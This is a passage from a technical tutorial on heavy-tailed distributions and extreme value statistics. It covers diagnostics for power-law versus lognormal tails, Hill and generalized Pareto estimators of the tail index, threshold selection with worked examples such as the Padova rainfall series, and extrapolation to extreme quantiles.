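The lognormal example gives a nearly straight rising line, with a theoretical mean excess of 164 at a threshold of 100, 273 at 200 and 462 at 400. The slope is about 1, which a forecaster would read as α = 2. The right-hand end of a real plot is also very noisy, because each point there averages only a few observations. Belzile and Davison (2026), in *Choosing the Threshold in Extreme Value Analysis*, advise adding uncertainty bands for this reason.

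Cooke and Nieboer divide the sample at random into groups of 10 or 50, add up each group and plot the mean excess of the sums. If the variance is infinite, the sums have the same tail parameter as the original data, so the plot should keep its shape. With finite variance, the sums approach a normal distribution and the slope collapses. The plot kept its shape for American flood claims adjusted for income, but not for crop-insurance claims. The method also has trouble near the boundary between finite and infinite variance. In samples of 5,000, a Pareto with α = 2 behaved much like a stretched exponential with τ = 0.5, which has finite moments of every order.

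The mean excess plot is misleading when α is 1 or below, because the theoretical mean excess is infinite at every threshold u but any sample produces a finite curve. For α below 1, a few very large values make up most of the sample total. Raising u through the bulk of the data then hardly changes the sum of the excesses, while the number of exceedances falls like u^(-α). The plotted average therefore rises roughly like u^α, at a height that depends on the few largest values. The formula for estimating α from the slope, α = 1 + 1/slope, gives an answer above 1 for every rising line, so a forecaster who relies on the plot will never discover an infinite mean.

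In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) raises this objection to an analysis of historical epidemics that used the plot while estimating α below 1. Chen and Wang give the same warning and point to a replacement, proposed by Bernhard Klar in 2023, that requires no finite moments.

### The maximum-to-sum ratio

This check tests which moments are finite. It raises every observation to the power p and divides the largest result by the sum of all the results. As the sample grows, the ratio tends to zero if the p-th moment is finite. If α is below p, the largest term and the sum both grow like n^(p/α), and the ratio keeps fluctuating instead of tending to zero. Forecasters usually plot it against the number of observations for p = 1, 2, 3 and 4.

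The theorem does not specify how large the sample has to be. In the lognormal example, half of the second moment comes from values that occur about once in 32,000 draws. With 5,000 draws, the largest square typically makes up around 30 percent of the sum of squares, about the same as for a Pareto with α = 1.5, whose variance is infinite. The ratio for p = 1 works better here, falling to a few percent, but it fails for wider lognormals. At σ = 3.6, half of the mean comes from values that occur once in about 6,300 draws, so a sample of a hundred provides almost no evidence about whether the mean is finite.

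### The coefficient of variation of the logarithms

The three plots are judged by eye, whereas the log coefficient-of-variation test directly compares a power law with a lognormal. The forecaster chooses a threshold u, takes log(X/u) for every observation above it, and divides the standard deviation of these logarithms by their mean. If the tail is Pareto, the logarithms are exponential and the ratio is 1 in theory. If the tail is lognormal, they follow the upper part of a normal distribution and the ratio is below 1. The forecaster rejects the power law when the ratio falls below the 5th percentile of ratios from exponential samples of the same size, and repeats the test at other thresholds.

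Corral notes that this is equivalent to a likelihood-ratio test and is the most powerful unbiased test of the two models. A lognormal truncated below u has the power law as a limiting case, reached as σ² grows and μ falls with −μ/σ² held equal to α. The truncated lognormal therefore never fits worse than the power law, and the test is whether its extra parameter improves the fit by more than chance would.

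Even the best test needs many observations above the threshold to distinguish a lognormal from a power law. Above a threshold of 10, the lognormal example has about 624 exceedances and a theoretical ratio of 0.86. This is below the critical value of about 0.93, so the test will nearly always reject the power law. Above 100, the theoretical ratio is 0.92, but with 53 exceedances the critical value is only about 0.8, so the test will usually accept the power law. To have an even chance of rejecting it at that threshold, the test would need about 400 exceedances, or some 37,000 draws. A power law would therefore normally appear to fit the largest 50 observations even if they came from a lognormal.

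### A positive Hill estimate is not evidence

A positive Hill estimate of ξ can't show that the tail is fat, though many analyses report positive estimates of ξ as if they did. The Hill estimate is positive for any sample because it averages log(X/u) over the observations above u. On the top 1 percent of an exponential sample, it is about 0.18, or α = 5.5, although the true ξ is zero. Fitting a Pareto by maximum likelihood is the same calculation. *Fitting and goodness-of-fit test of non-truncated and truncated power-law distributions* (2012) points out that the data enter that calculation only through their geometric mean, so any two samples with the same geometric mean give the same exponent, whether or not either follows a power law.

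How the estimate changes with the threshold is more informative. Corral derives the average Hill estimate at each threshold for a lognormal. With σ = 2, it corresponds to an α of 1.0 at a threshold of 10, 1.5 at 100 and 2.0 at 1,000. An exact Pareto doesn't produce this drift, but some other regularly varying tails do, such as the earlier example with L(x) = log x. A steady rise in α is therefore evidence against an exact power law but doesn't rule out regular variation.

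An estimator that can return zero or a negative number, such as maximum likelihood for the generalized Pareto distribution, avoids the built-in bias. But it estimates the tail's shape near the threshold, which can be far from the limiting shape. Belzile and Davison describe a "penultimate" shape parameter, equal to the derivative of S(x)/f(x). A generalized Pareto distribution with this shape often approximates the exceedances of a finite threshold better than one with the limiting ξ. For the lognormal with σ = 2, the limit is zero, but the penultimate value is 0.63 at 100 times the median and 0.36 at the 1-in-a-million level, so a careful analyst with a million observations would probably report a fat tail.

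### Simulating the rival model

Theory describes how the diagnostics behave as the sample size n grows, so a forecaster can use simulation to see how they behave at the actual n. The forecaster fits the rival model, usually a lognormal truncated from below, and draws many samples of size n from it. They compute every diagnostic on each sample, check whether the values from the real data fall within the simulated spread, and then repeat the procedure with a fitted power law. If only one model reproduces the real values, that is evidence for it over the other. If both do, the diagnostics can't separate them.

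Corral applied the lognormal half of this procedure to a list of 72 epidemics. The real data were indistinguishable from the simulated samples on the mean-excess plot, the maximum-to-sum ratio, the log coefficient of variation and the drift in α. The diagnostics are also erratic at this sample size. In the simulations, the number of top observations for which the test accepted a power law ranged from 3 to 68 and averaged 23, although every sample came from a lognormal. The match means that these diagnostics aren't evidence for a fat tail, but it doesn't establish that the lognormal is right, because Corral estimated its parameters from the same data.

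The maximum-to-sum plot depends on whether the largest event comes early or late in the data, so Corral ordered each simulated sample to match the real data, with its largest value, second largest value and so on in the same positions.

### The Clauset procedure and what it tests

Simulation was already at the centre of the recipe that Clauset and colleagues published, which became the standard test for power laws in many sciences. It has three steps:

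1. For each possible cutoff, fit a Pareto to the data above it by maximum likelihood. Keep the cutoff that minimizes the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the fitted and observed distribution functions.
2. Generate a large number of artificial data sets from the fitted model, refit each one from scratch, and record its distance. The p-value is the share of artificial distances larger than the real one. Reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.
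3. Compare the likelihood of the Pareto with that of alternatives such as the lognormal, and declare a winner only if the difference is too large to be chance.

They tried it on 24 data sets that other researchers had described as power laws. Seventeen passed the second step, but the third step seldom singled out one distribution. The test ruled out the lognormal for only one data set, the sizes of web downloads, and the power law fitted that one poorly too. Only the word frequencies in *Moby Dick* were rated "good", meaning that the power law fitted and no alternative was plausible. War deaths, terrorist attacks and city populations were all compatible with a power law, a lognormal and a stretched exponential.

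The recipe was a clear improvement on drawing lines through histograms, but passing its test is weak evidence in a small sample. In the original paper's trials, lognormal and exponential samples of up to 100 observations typically passed the second step too. Later critics have objected to how the recipe chooses the cutoff, and Corral prefers a different rule. The more basic criticism is that the second step tests whether the tail is exactly Pareto above the cutoff, with L constant, and a regularly varying tail need not be.

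### The dispute over scale-free networks

Network researchers argued publicly over the difference between those two hypotheses. A node's degree is the number of links it has, and researchers call a network scale-free when its degrees follow a power law. In 1999 Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert reported such power laws in three real networks and proposed preferential attachment as the mechanism, in which new nodes tend to link to nodes that already have many links. Scale-free networks then became a standard model in the field.

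Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, applied the Clauset procedure to 928 network data sets. Only 4 percent reached their strongest category of evidence for scale-free structure, and 49 percent showed no evidence of it. A lognormal fitted better than a power law in 48 percent of cases and worse in 12 percent, and the comparison was inconclusive in 40 percent.

In *Scale-Free Networks Well Done*, a reply to an earlier version of that paper, Voitalov, van der Hoorn and colleagues (2018) tested for regular variation instead. They estimated ξ in 115 networks, each with more than 1,000 nodes, using the Hill estimator and two others that can return zero or negative values. They called a network power-law if all three estimates exceeded 1/4, which corresponds to α below 4. By this standard, 49 percent of the undirected networks were power-law. Directed networks have separate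 distributions for incoming and outgoing links, and in 82 percent of these networks at least one of the two distributions qualified.

The two tests can disagree on networks grown by preferential attachment. In the simplest form, each new node adds one link, and in a large network the share of nodes with at least k links is close to 2/(k(k + 1)). This is regularly varying with α = 2, since it equals k^(-2) multiplied by 2/(1 + 1/k), and that factor tends to 2 as k grows. It is not an exact power law, because doubling k from 1 to 2 divides the share by 3, while doubling a large k divides it by about 4. With enough nodes, a test for an exact power law will reject this distribution unless it sets a high cutoff and discards most of the data. Voitalov and colleagues found that the Clauset fitting routine performed much worse than their estimators on networks of this type.

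The figures of 4 and 49 percent are not directly comparable, though. Broido and Clauset's strongest category also requires α to lie between 1 and 2, so a perfect Pareto distribution with α = 2.5 would fail it. Fungal growth networks, none of which looked scale-free, made up 28 percent of their collection, although leaving them out raises the share in the strongest category only to 5 percent. For 29 percent of the data sets, or 40 percent without the fungi, the test could not reject a power law for at least half of the derived graphs, which was their weakest category of direct evidence.

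Voitalov and colleagues admit that their cutoff of 1/4 is arbitrary. It is also lenient towards lognormals. With σ = 2, the penultimate shape stays above 1/4 even at the 1-in-a-million level, so a large network with lognormal degrees would very likely be classified as power-law. Their result supports the claim that many networks have tails that look regularly varying over the observed range, which is compatible with the finding that a lognormal usually fits as well. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, suggests that adjusting the terminology would remove the controversy. Clearer terms would remove much of it, but forecasters would still not know which model to extrapolate.

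### What no finite sample can settle

Under regular variation, S(x) can take any shape below any fixed level. Voitalov and colleagues conclude that no test can establish or refute regular variation from a finite sample, and they give two examples. The first distribution is uniform except for a Pareto tail that contains 0.02 percent of the probability. It is fat-tailed with α = 1, but a sample of far fewer than 5,000 values will probably contain none from the tail, and the estimates will then indicate that the quantity is bounded. The second is a Pareto with α = 1 multiplied by an exponential cutoff at 500. It is not fat-tailed, but samples of up to a few hundred values look as though they came from a fat-tailed distribution.

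Such cases also arise naturally. Suppose a network grows by adding nodes, and the probability that a new node links to an existing one grows like the 1.15th power of the existing node's degree. The limiting degree distribution is then not regularly varying. Yet in one version of this model, the degrees look like a clean power law until the network has around 10^17 nodes.

A forecaster can test for regular variation only after restricting L, for example by assuming that it is constant above some level or that the only alternative is a lognormal, and the result depends on that restriction. Clauset and colleagues therefore recommend looking for a mechanism when the tests are inconclusive. For a quantity that grows multiplicatively, this means asking whether the distribution of the growth exponent is closer to normal or to exponential.

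The choice hardly affects forecasts within the range of the data, where both models fit. It matters more the further the forecaster extrapolates. Suppose someone fits a Pareto to the lognormal example above a threshold of 100 and gets the average result, α = 1.47:

| Chance of exceeding the level | True lognormal level | Level from the fitted Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 483 | 502 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,700 | 2,420 |
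| 1 in 100,000 | 5,060 | 11,600 |
| 1 in a million | 13,500 | 56,000 |

With 5,000 observations, using the wrong model causes an error of 4 percent at the 1-in-1,000 level, far less than the sampling error. At the 1-in-a-million level, it overstates the true value by a factor of four. Corral agrees that the power law is the more cautious choice for risk management, since it assigns a higher probability to the most extreme events, but stresses that a lognormal can also imply enormous risks.

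The choice between a lognormal and a Pareto tail can determine whether the mean is finite. A lognormal with σ = 3.6 has a mean about 650 times its median. A Pareto fitted to the same quantity above ten times the median has an α of about 0.46, so its mean is infinite.

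## Estimating the tail parameter and choosing the threshold

A forecaster who treats a tail as regularly varying needs a value for α, and only the largest observations carry much information about it. Practitioners mostly use the Hill estimator or a fitted generalized Pareto distribution, applied only to the data above a threshold u. Moving u can change the estimate by more than its stated standard error.

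### The Hill estimator

Bruce Hill proposed the estimator in 1975. When the tail is exactly Pareto above u, the log exceedances, log(X/u), are exponential, as in the log coefficient-of-variation test, and their mean is 1/α, which is ξ. If there are k of them, y₁ to y_k, the logarithm of their joint density is

k log α − α(y₁ + … + y_k).

The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to α is k/α − (y₁ + … + y_k), which is zero when α equals k divided by the sum. The maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ is therefore the average of log(X/u) over the exceedances, and the estimate of α is the reciprocal of that average. The second derivative is −k/α², which gives a standard error of α/√k for α and, by the same reasoning, ξ/√k for ξ. Nicolau and Rodrigues (2015) point out in *A New Regression-Based Tail Index Estimator* that if L is not constant above u, the estimator is only approximately maximum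 likelihood and its accuracy is less clear.

The calculation can be done by hand. Suppose the table lists the ten largest flood losses in a record, in millions, and the eleventh largest, 20, serves as the threshold.

| Loss | 70 | 48 | 38 | 33 | 30 | 27 | 25 | 23 | 22 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log(loss/20) | 1.253 | 0.875 | 0.642 | 0.501 | 0.405 | 0.300 | 0.223 | 0.140 | 0.095 | 0.049 |

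The logarithms sum to 4.48, so ξ is about 0.448 and α is 1/0.448, or 2.23. The standard error is 2.23/√10, about 0.71, and a 95 percent interval runs from 0.85 to 3.6. Ten losses are therefore too few to tell whether the mean is finite. The estimate is less sensitive to the largest loss than the mean is. If that loss were 700 instead of 70, the mean of the ten would nearly triple, from 33.7 to 96.7, while α would fall from 2.23 to 1.47.

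Published formulas differ slightly, and the difference matters when k is small. Chen and Wang use the k-th largest observation as the threshold, so one of the k logarithms is always zero, and they mention variants that divide by k − 1 instead of k. For the ten losses above 20, dividing by ten, as they do, gives an estimate of 2.50, while dividing by nine gives 2.25.

For a more realistic example, suppose an insurer has records of 1,000 losses, of which the largest 50 exceed 10 million, and log(loss/10 million) averages 0.667 over those 50. The estimate of α is then 1.5, with a standard error of 1.5/√50 = 0.21 and a 95 percent interval of about 1.08 to 1.92.

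That interval treats the estimate of α as normal. It is equally common to treat the estimate of ξ as normal and then take reciprocals, which gives an interval of 1.17 to 2.08. For an exact Pareto tail, the sum of the logarithms has a gamma distribution, which gives an exact interval of 1.11 to 1.94. All three intervals exclude an infinite mean, the first only narrowly. The second includes values of α above 2 but the exact interval doesn't, so we can't tell from these data whether the variance is finite.

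Overestimating α is usually more dangerous than underestimating it, because an overestimate makes catastrophes look rarer than they are. If the true α is 1.5 and the estimate is 1.8, the extrapolated chance of a loss more than 100 times the threshold is about a quarter of the true chance. Gösgens, van Parys and Zwart (2026), in *Large and Moderate Deviations for Conservative Tail-Index Estimation*, therefore multiply the Hill estimate of α by 1 − θ, for some θ between 0 and 1. With θ = 0.2, the insurer's estimate of 1.5 becomes 1.2. If the tail is exactly Pareto and the estimate uses 50 exceedances, this lowers the chance of overestimating α from 52 percent to about 7 percent.

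This protection introduces a bias that persists however large the sample, since the estimate now converges to 0.8α. Gösgens and colleagues prove that, in large samples, no other estimator that uses the same k observations and doesn't depend on the unit of measurement gives the same protection with less bias. Their guarantee applies to each regularly varying distribution separately as the sample grows. No useful estimator could satisfy it for all of them at a given sample size, because a distribution's true tail behavior may appear only beyond the range of the data.

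### Fitting the generalized Pareto distribution

The alternative is to fit both parameters of the generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses y = X − u. The forecaster searches numerically for the σ and ξ that maximize

−k log σ − (1 + 1/ξ) Σ log(1 + ξy/σ).

At the maximum of the likelihood, ξ equals the average of log(1 + ξy/σ). If σ were equal to ξu, then 1 + ξy/σ would equal X/u, and this average would be the Hill estimate. So the Hill estimator is a generalized Pareto fit that assumes σ = ξu instead of estimating σ.

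Estimating σ as well makes the estimate of ξ much less certain. In large samples, the variance of the Hill estimate is ξ²/k and that of the generalized Pareto estimate is (1 + ξ)²/k. The second is 6.25 times as large as the first at ξ = 2/3 and 25 times as large at ξ = 0.25. If a generalized Pareto fit to the insurer's 50 losses also gave ξ = 0.667, the standard error would be 0.24 instead of 0.09. The 95 percent interval for ξ would run from 0.20 to 1.13, or α from 4.9 down to 0.89, so it would no longer exclude an infinite mean.

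The extra parameter has two advantages. It allows ξ to be zero or negative, as noted earlier, and it keeps the fit the same when a constant is added to every observation. Adding 20 to each of the eleven flood losses doesn't change the true tail parameter, because a fixed amount becomes negligible far enough out in the tail. It doesn't change the excesses over the threshold either, so the generalized Pareto fit gives the same ξ. The Hill estimate of α, however, rises from 2.23 to 3.78. Such shifts can easily occur in practice, for example when one insurer records losses before subtracting the deductible and another records them afterwards.

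Hydrologists often replace maximum likelihood with L-moments, which are weighted averages of the sorted data and behave well in small samples. The formulas that Belzile and Davison give for this method assume ξ is below 1 and can't return a value above 1, so the method, like the slope of a mean-excess plot, can't detect an infinite mean. Maximum likelihood can return values above 1, but it can be badly biased when there are few exceedances.

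### Rank-size regression and its standard error

Economists often estimate α by regressing the logarithm of each observation's rank on the logarithm of its size, which fits a line to the log-log plot. The trial by Clauset and colleagues showed that the standard error from this regression is far too small. Regression software calculates it as if the points scattered independently around the line, but sorted observations are correlated.

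Gabaix and Ibragimov (2009), in *RANK-1/2*, simulated samples of 50 from a Pareto distribution with α = 1. The ordinary regression's estimates averaged 0.924 and had a standard deviation of 0.185, but the standard errors it reported averaged only 0.024. An interval of two reported standard errors either side of the estimate would miss the true value about four times in five.

They subtract one half from each rank before taking logarithms. In a Pareto sample, the expected logarithm of the t-th largest value falls with t in proportion to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(t − 1), and log(t − 1/2) follows that sum more closely than log t does. They also use √(2/k) times the estimate as the standard error. In the same simulation, estimates from the corrected regression averaged 1.011, and the standard error was 0.202, close to the estimates' actual spread of 0.199.

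Even the corrected regression has twice the variance of the Hill estimator when the tail is exactly Pareto, so for the insurer's 50 losses its standard error would be 0.30 instead of 0.21. Nicolau and Rodrigues propose a regression that evaluates the empirical survival function at fixed points instead of at the sorted observations. It has the same large-sample variance as the corrected rank regression, but in their simulations it was less sensitive than the Hill estimator to how much of the sample the analyst treats as tail.

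### How the threshold trades bias for variance

Every standard error so far assumes that L is constant above the threshold. Lowering the threshold uses more observations and shrinks the standard error, but it also adds data from a range where L still varies.

A Burr distribution with τ = 0.75, c = 2 and κ = 1 shows how large the effect can be. Its α is 1.5. The table gives the typical Hill estimate from a sample of 1,000 as k increases. The last column combines the bias and standard error as the square root of the sum of their squares.

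| k | Typical estimate of α | Standard error | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 25 | 1.34 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 50 | 1.27 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| 100 | 1.17 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 200 | 1.03 | 0.07 | 0.47 |
| 400 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.69 |

Using the top 400 observations, the forecaster would report, apparently with great confidence, that the mean is infinite when it is finite. At k = 200, the 95 percent interval runs from 0.89 to 1.17, well below the true value. The interval doesn't widen to account for the bias because its formula contains only the estimate and k.

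To describe this bias in general, statisticians add an assumption about how quickly the tail approaches a power law. Let U(t) be the level that a draw exceeds with probability 1/t. Regular variation means that U(tx)/U(t) tends to x^ξ as t grows. Second-order regular variation also specifies the leading error:

log U(tx) − log U(t) − ξ log x ≈ A(t)(x^ρ − 1)/ρ.

Here A(t) tends to 0 and behaves roughly like t^ρ, where ρ ≤ 0. The more negative ρ is, the sooner the tail looks like a power law. At ρ = 0, the fraction (x^ρ − 1)/ρ becomes log x.

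The bias of the Hill estimator follows in two steps. The threshold is close to U(n/k), and the exceedances are close to U(xn/k), where x is a Pareto variable with α = 1. The average of log x is then 1, and the average of (x^ρ − 1)/ρ is 1/(1 − ρ). Averaging the log ratios therefore gives

Hill estimate ≈ ξ + ξZ/√k + A(n/k)/(1 − ρ),

where Z is a standard normal variable. The second term is the sampling error, which shrinks as k grows. The third is the bias, which grows with k because n/k falls.

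The sign of A determines the direction of the error. For the Burr distribution, A(t) is ξt^(-1/c), which is positive, so the Hill estimator makes the tail look too fat. Adding a positive constant to Pareto data makes A negative, which is why the estimate of α rose in the flood example. Gösgens and colleagues warn that when A is negative and the bias is large compared with the sampling error, the estimator is almost certain to overestimate α.

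Fitting a generalized Pareto distribution removes the bias that comes from adding a constant, but other bias can remain. For another Burr distribution, with ξ = 0.5, Belzile and Davison fitted a million exceedances of the 80th percentile and estimated ξ as 0.47. The Hill estimator would average 0.56 at the same threshold, an error in the opposite direction.

If A(t) = ξβt^ρ with ρ below 0, the combined error is smallest when

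k = [(1 − ρ)² n^(-2ρ)/(−2ρβ²)]^(1/(1-2ρ)).

For the Burr distribution in the table, ρ is −1/2 and β is 1, so the best k is 1.5√n. That is 47 for a sample of 1,000 (4.7 percent) and 474 for a sample of 100,000 (0.47 percent). Chen and Wang repeat a rule of thumb that k should be 1 to 5 percent of n, which works for the smaller sample. For the larger one, keeping 5 percent would give the same biased estimate of 1.27 with a standard error of only 0.02.

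Even with the best k, the error in this example shrinks only like n^(-1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data. When L(x) = log x, ρ is 0 and the bias shrinks like 1/log(n/k), too slowly to become small in any realistic sample.

### Correcting the bias

Since the leading bias has a known form, a forecaster can try to subtract it. The standard reduced-bias version multiplies the Hill estimate of ξ by

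1 − (β/(1 − ρ))(n/k)^ρ.

With the true ρ and β, this correction works very well on the Burr example. The corrected estimate of α is typically 1.49 at k = 50 and 1.47 at k = 200, where the uncorrected estimate is 1.03. The forecaster could then use four times as many observations, which would halve the standard error.

In practice ρ and β are unknown. Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes (2026), in *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators*, estimate them from a larger part of the sample than the one used for ξ. In theory this removes the leading bias without increasing the variance. They also propose replacing the correction factor with 2 − exp((β/(1 − ρ))(n/k)^ρ), which changes the smaller bias that remains, and apply the new factor to generalizations of the Hill estimator with an extra tuning parameter. The new versions perform better than the old ones for some distributions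 and settings but not for others, and no class of these estimators is best for all models and thresholds. On the Burr example at k = 200, the new factor would correct the Hill estimate of α to 1.58, further from 1.5 than the 1.47 from the simpler factor.

Belzile and Davison are sceptical of this approach because estimates of ρ are usually too noisy to be useful. They found methods that fix ρ tend to be more robust, even though the fixed value is generally wrong.

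Liang and Nolde (2026), in *Bias-corrected empirical likelihood-based inference for the tail index under heavy-tailed models*, fix ρ at −1. They start from the gaps between the logarithms of neighbouring sorted observations. After multiplication by its rank j, each gap is approximately exponential with mean

ξ + b(j/(k + 1))^(-ρ).

The Hill estimator is the average of these scaled gaps. Liang and Nolde estimate ξ and b together, so that b accounts for the trend in the gaps and ξ is their level at the extreme end of the sample. The correction multiplies the large-sample variance by ((1 − ρ)/ρ)², which is 4 at ρ = −1, so the standard error doubles. If the true ρ is −1/2, as in the Burr example, fixing it at −1 still removes 60 percent of the leading bias. The correction is worthwhile when the forecaster also raises k, since four times as many exceedances restore the original precision.

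In simulations with samples of 500 from Student t and Burr distributions, the usual Hill interval often contained the true value much less than 95 percent of the time. The corrected interval's coverage mostly stayed near 95 percent for moderate k and ρ between −1 and −0.5, but it worsened as ρ approached 0.

They also applied both methods to the sizes of 2,785 distinct files that web users at Boston University requested in 1994. The Hill estimate of ξ settles at about 1.30 (α ≈ 0.77) when k is between 470 and 680, and the large-sample formula gives a 95 percent interval of about 1.19 to 1.41. The corrected estimate settles at about 1.10 (α ≈ 0.91) when k is between 600 and 750, with an interval of about 0.93 to 1.27. An analyst using the Hill estimator would conclude that the mean file size is infinite, but the corrected interval includes values of ξ below 1, for which the mean is finite.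 The corrected slope also fits the largest tenth of the files better.

*A hybrid-Hill estimator enabled by heavy-tailed block maxima* (2025) estimates the tail parameter from the maxima of blocks of data. The second-order parameter in the estimator's bias equals −1 for a wide range of distributions, so there is less need to guess it.

### Comparing more than 40 ways to choose the threshold

Belzile and Davison reviewed more than 40 procedures for choosing the threshold and tested most of them in two simulation studies. They judged the procedures by how well they estimated the 0.999 quantile, the level that one draw in 1,000 exceeds, because users seldom need ξ itself. An error in ξ can also matter little if an error in σ offsets it.

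The first study covered 18 procedures that use generalized Pareto fits. It drew samples of 2,000 from 16 distributions, including the lognormal, Burr, Fréchet and Student t, and allowed thresholds between the 80th and 98th percentiles. The second study covered 21 procedures, nearly all based on the Hill estimator. Further tests varied the sample size from 1,000 to 4,000 and checked the effect of rounding and of dependence between successive observations.

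The first study's benchmark was an "oracle" that knows the true quantile and picks the threshold whose estimate comes closest to it. No real procedure can match this. The choice of procedure mattered, but even the best had a typical error more than twice the oracle's. Across procedures, the ratio ranged from 2.2 to 3.2 for lognormal samples and from 2.9 to 4.8 for the positive half of a Cauchy distribution, where ξ is 1.

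No procedure was best across all the distributions, and many of the automatic ones chose the lowest candidate threshold. Two of the generalized Pareto procedures did reasonably well. TAILS, published by Thomas Collings and colleagues in 2025, chooses the threshold by how well the fit matches the largest observations. The procedure by Paul Northrop, Nicolas Attalides and Philip Jonathan scores each threshold by how well its fit predicts observations left out of the fit, and can then average over the thresholds instead of picking one.

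The ranking of the Hill-based procedures depended on ξ. A method by Armelle Guillou and Peter Hall, which raises k until the scaled gaps between log observations stop looking exponential, had the lowest bias for the quantile. A method by Martin Bladt, Hansjörg Albrecher and Jan Beirlant, which leaves out the lower exceedances when judging stability, had the lowest mean squared errors for ξ of 0.5 or more. Matching the fitted tail to the observed quantiles gave the lowest mean squared errors for ξ below 0.25. Procedures that minimize an estimate of the combined error, as in the formula for the best k, were accurate on average but sometimes failed very badly on individual data sets.

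These results apply better to rainfall and river levels than to catastrophe losses. Belzile and Davison regard ξ between −0.5 and 0.25 as realistic for most environmental data, and ξ near 1 as unrealistic outside particular financial and network applications. They report that the generalized Pareto fit gets worse once ξ reaches 0.5. A forecaster of insurance losses, where ξ is often higher, should give more weight to the heavy-tailed part of the study.

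### The Padova rainfall series

Belzile and Davison also ran the procedures on daily rainfall in Padova, Italy, for July to September from 1878 to 2016. The series contains 3,311 daily totals above 2 millimetres. They wanted to estimate the 100-year level, which the wettest day of a summer exceeds with probability 1/100. The table shows some of the results.

| Estimator | Threshold (mm) | Exceedances | ξ | 100-year level (mm) |
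|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generalized Pareto | 13.6 | 663 | 0.08 | 110 |
| Generalized Pareto | 22.5 | 332 | 0.12 | 115 |
| Generalized Pareto | 37.9 | 100 | 0.24 | 125 |
| Generalized Pareto | 53.1 | 34 | 0.09 | 117 |
| Hill | 16.0 | 548 | 0.51 | 348 |
| Hill | 25.4 | 265 | 0.37 | 176 |
| Hill | 33.4 | 138 | 0.32 | 144 |
| Hill | 43.5 | 62 | 0.29 | 132 |
| Hill | 76.6 | 10 | 0.20 | 114 |

Across all the generalized Pareto procedures, the threshold ranged from 13.6 to 53.1 millimetres and ξ from 0.07 to 0.24, but the 100-year level stayed between 108 and 125 millimetres. The fitted σ compensates for changes in ξ, so the fitted tail stays much the same.

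The Hill estimator has no second parameter to adjust. The 21 procedures in the other group gave 100-year levels from 48 to 348 millimetres. A true 100-year level should be exceeded only once or twice in 139 summers. The 48-millimetre estimate is plainly wrong, because more than 40 days in the record exceeded it. Only one day exceeded 117.6 millimetres. In Belzile and Davison's results, 14 of the 21 levels are higher than any from the generalized Pareto fits, although they write that this group mostly gives lower levels.

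The series suits the generalized Pareto distribution because ξ is small, and the Hill estimator performs poorly when ξ is small. Even when tails are fatter, the procedures choose different thresholds. On a standard set of 2,167 Danish fire insurance losses, the Hill-based procedures kept between 17 and 1,796 observations, and the generalized Pareto procedures kept between 22 and 434.

### A working routine

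Belzile and Davison conclude that there is usually no correct threshold, because most distributions change gradually from their bulk to their tail. A forecaster can still avoid the worst errors by trying many thresholds and including the variation in their results in the final uncertainty.

The first step is to fix the range of k before looking at any estimates. Belzile and Davison suggest at least 20 exceedances. They also found that many Hill-based procedures became erratic when the allowed thresholds extended into the middle of the sample, so the upper end of the range should stay well inside the tail.

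The next step is to plot the Hill and generalized Pareto estimates of ξ against k, with their intervals and a logarithmic scale for k. The usual advice is to look for a flat stretch. Chen and Wang show such a plot for the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, where the Hill estimate of α levels off at about 0.85 near the top 5 percent of the data. They also mention one for AT&T share-price data that never levels off; Sidney Resnick calls the worst cases "Hill horror plots".

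A short flat stretch is weak evidence because neighbouring estimates share most of their data. For an exact Pareto tail, the correlation between the Hill estimates at k = 50 and k = 60 is √(50/60), or 0.91, and they typically differ by only about 6 percent. The estimate should stay level while k at least doubles or triples. If it drifts steadily, L is probably still affecting it, and a bias-corrected estimate gives some idea of how much. A large gap between the Hill and generalized Pareto estimates is another reason to raise the threshold, or to check whether someone has added a constant to the data or subtracted one from it.

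Forecasters should report estimates of α over the whole plausible range of k, with the k used for each. A single α with its standard error doesn't reflect the choice of threshold, and two analysts who choose different thresholds for the same data can publish intervals that don't overlap.

Finally, whatever the forecaster calculates from α should reflect the uncertainty about the threshold. The forecaster can repeat the whole analysis on resampled data, choosing a new threshold each time, or average over thresholds, as Northrop and his co-authors do. Resampling single observations is valid only if they are independent. For Padova, the average over thresholds gives ξ = 0.13 and a 100-year level of 119 millimetres. In the simulations, Northrop's method gave most thresholds roughly equal weight, with less for the highest ones. A forecaster without the software can therefore get a similar result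 by drawing the same number of values of α from the estimate at each threshold and pooling them.

In the Burr example, the typical 95 percent interval at k = 100 alone is 0.94 to 1.40, which misses the true value of 1.5. Pooling the estimates at k = 25, 50 and 100 widens the interval to about 0.89 to 1.74.

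## Forecasting extreme values from a fitted tail

An insurer with 1,000 recorded losses can't estimate the 1-in-10,000 loss from the data alone. There is about a 90 percent chance that none of them was that high, so the insurer has to extend the fitted tail to that level. The same fit gives the average of the losses beyond that level and the likely size of the largest loss still to come.

### The level exceeded with probability p

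Of the n observations, k exceed the threshold u, so the estimated chance of exceeding u is k/n. If the tail above u is Pareto, then for x above u

S(x) ≈ (k/n)(x/u)^(-α).

Setting S(q) equal to p and solving for q gives

q = u (k/(np))^(1/α).

Ishay Weissman proposed this estimate in 1978. *A refined Weissman estimator for extreme quantiles* (Allouche, El Methni and Girard, 2022) calls k/(np) the extrapolation factor, which is how many times rarer the target is than a value above the threshold. Of the insurer's 1,000 losses, 50 are above 10 million, and the estimated α is 1.5. For p = 1/10,000, the factor is 0.05/0.0001 = 500, so the estimated 1-in-10,000 loss is 10 million × 500^(1/1.5), or about 630 million.

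The generalized Pareto version replaces (x/u)^(-α) with (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(-1/ξ). Solving for q in the same way gives the formula in Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026), *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory*:

q = u + (σ/ξ)[(k/(np))^ξ − 1].

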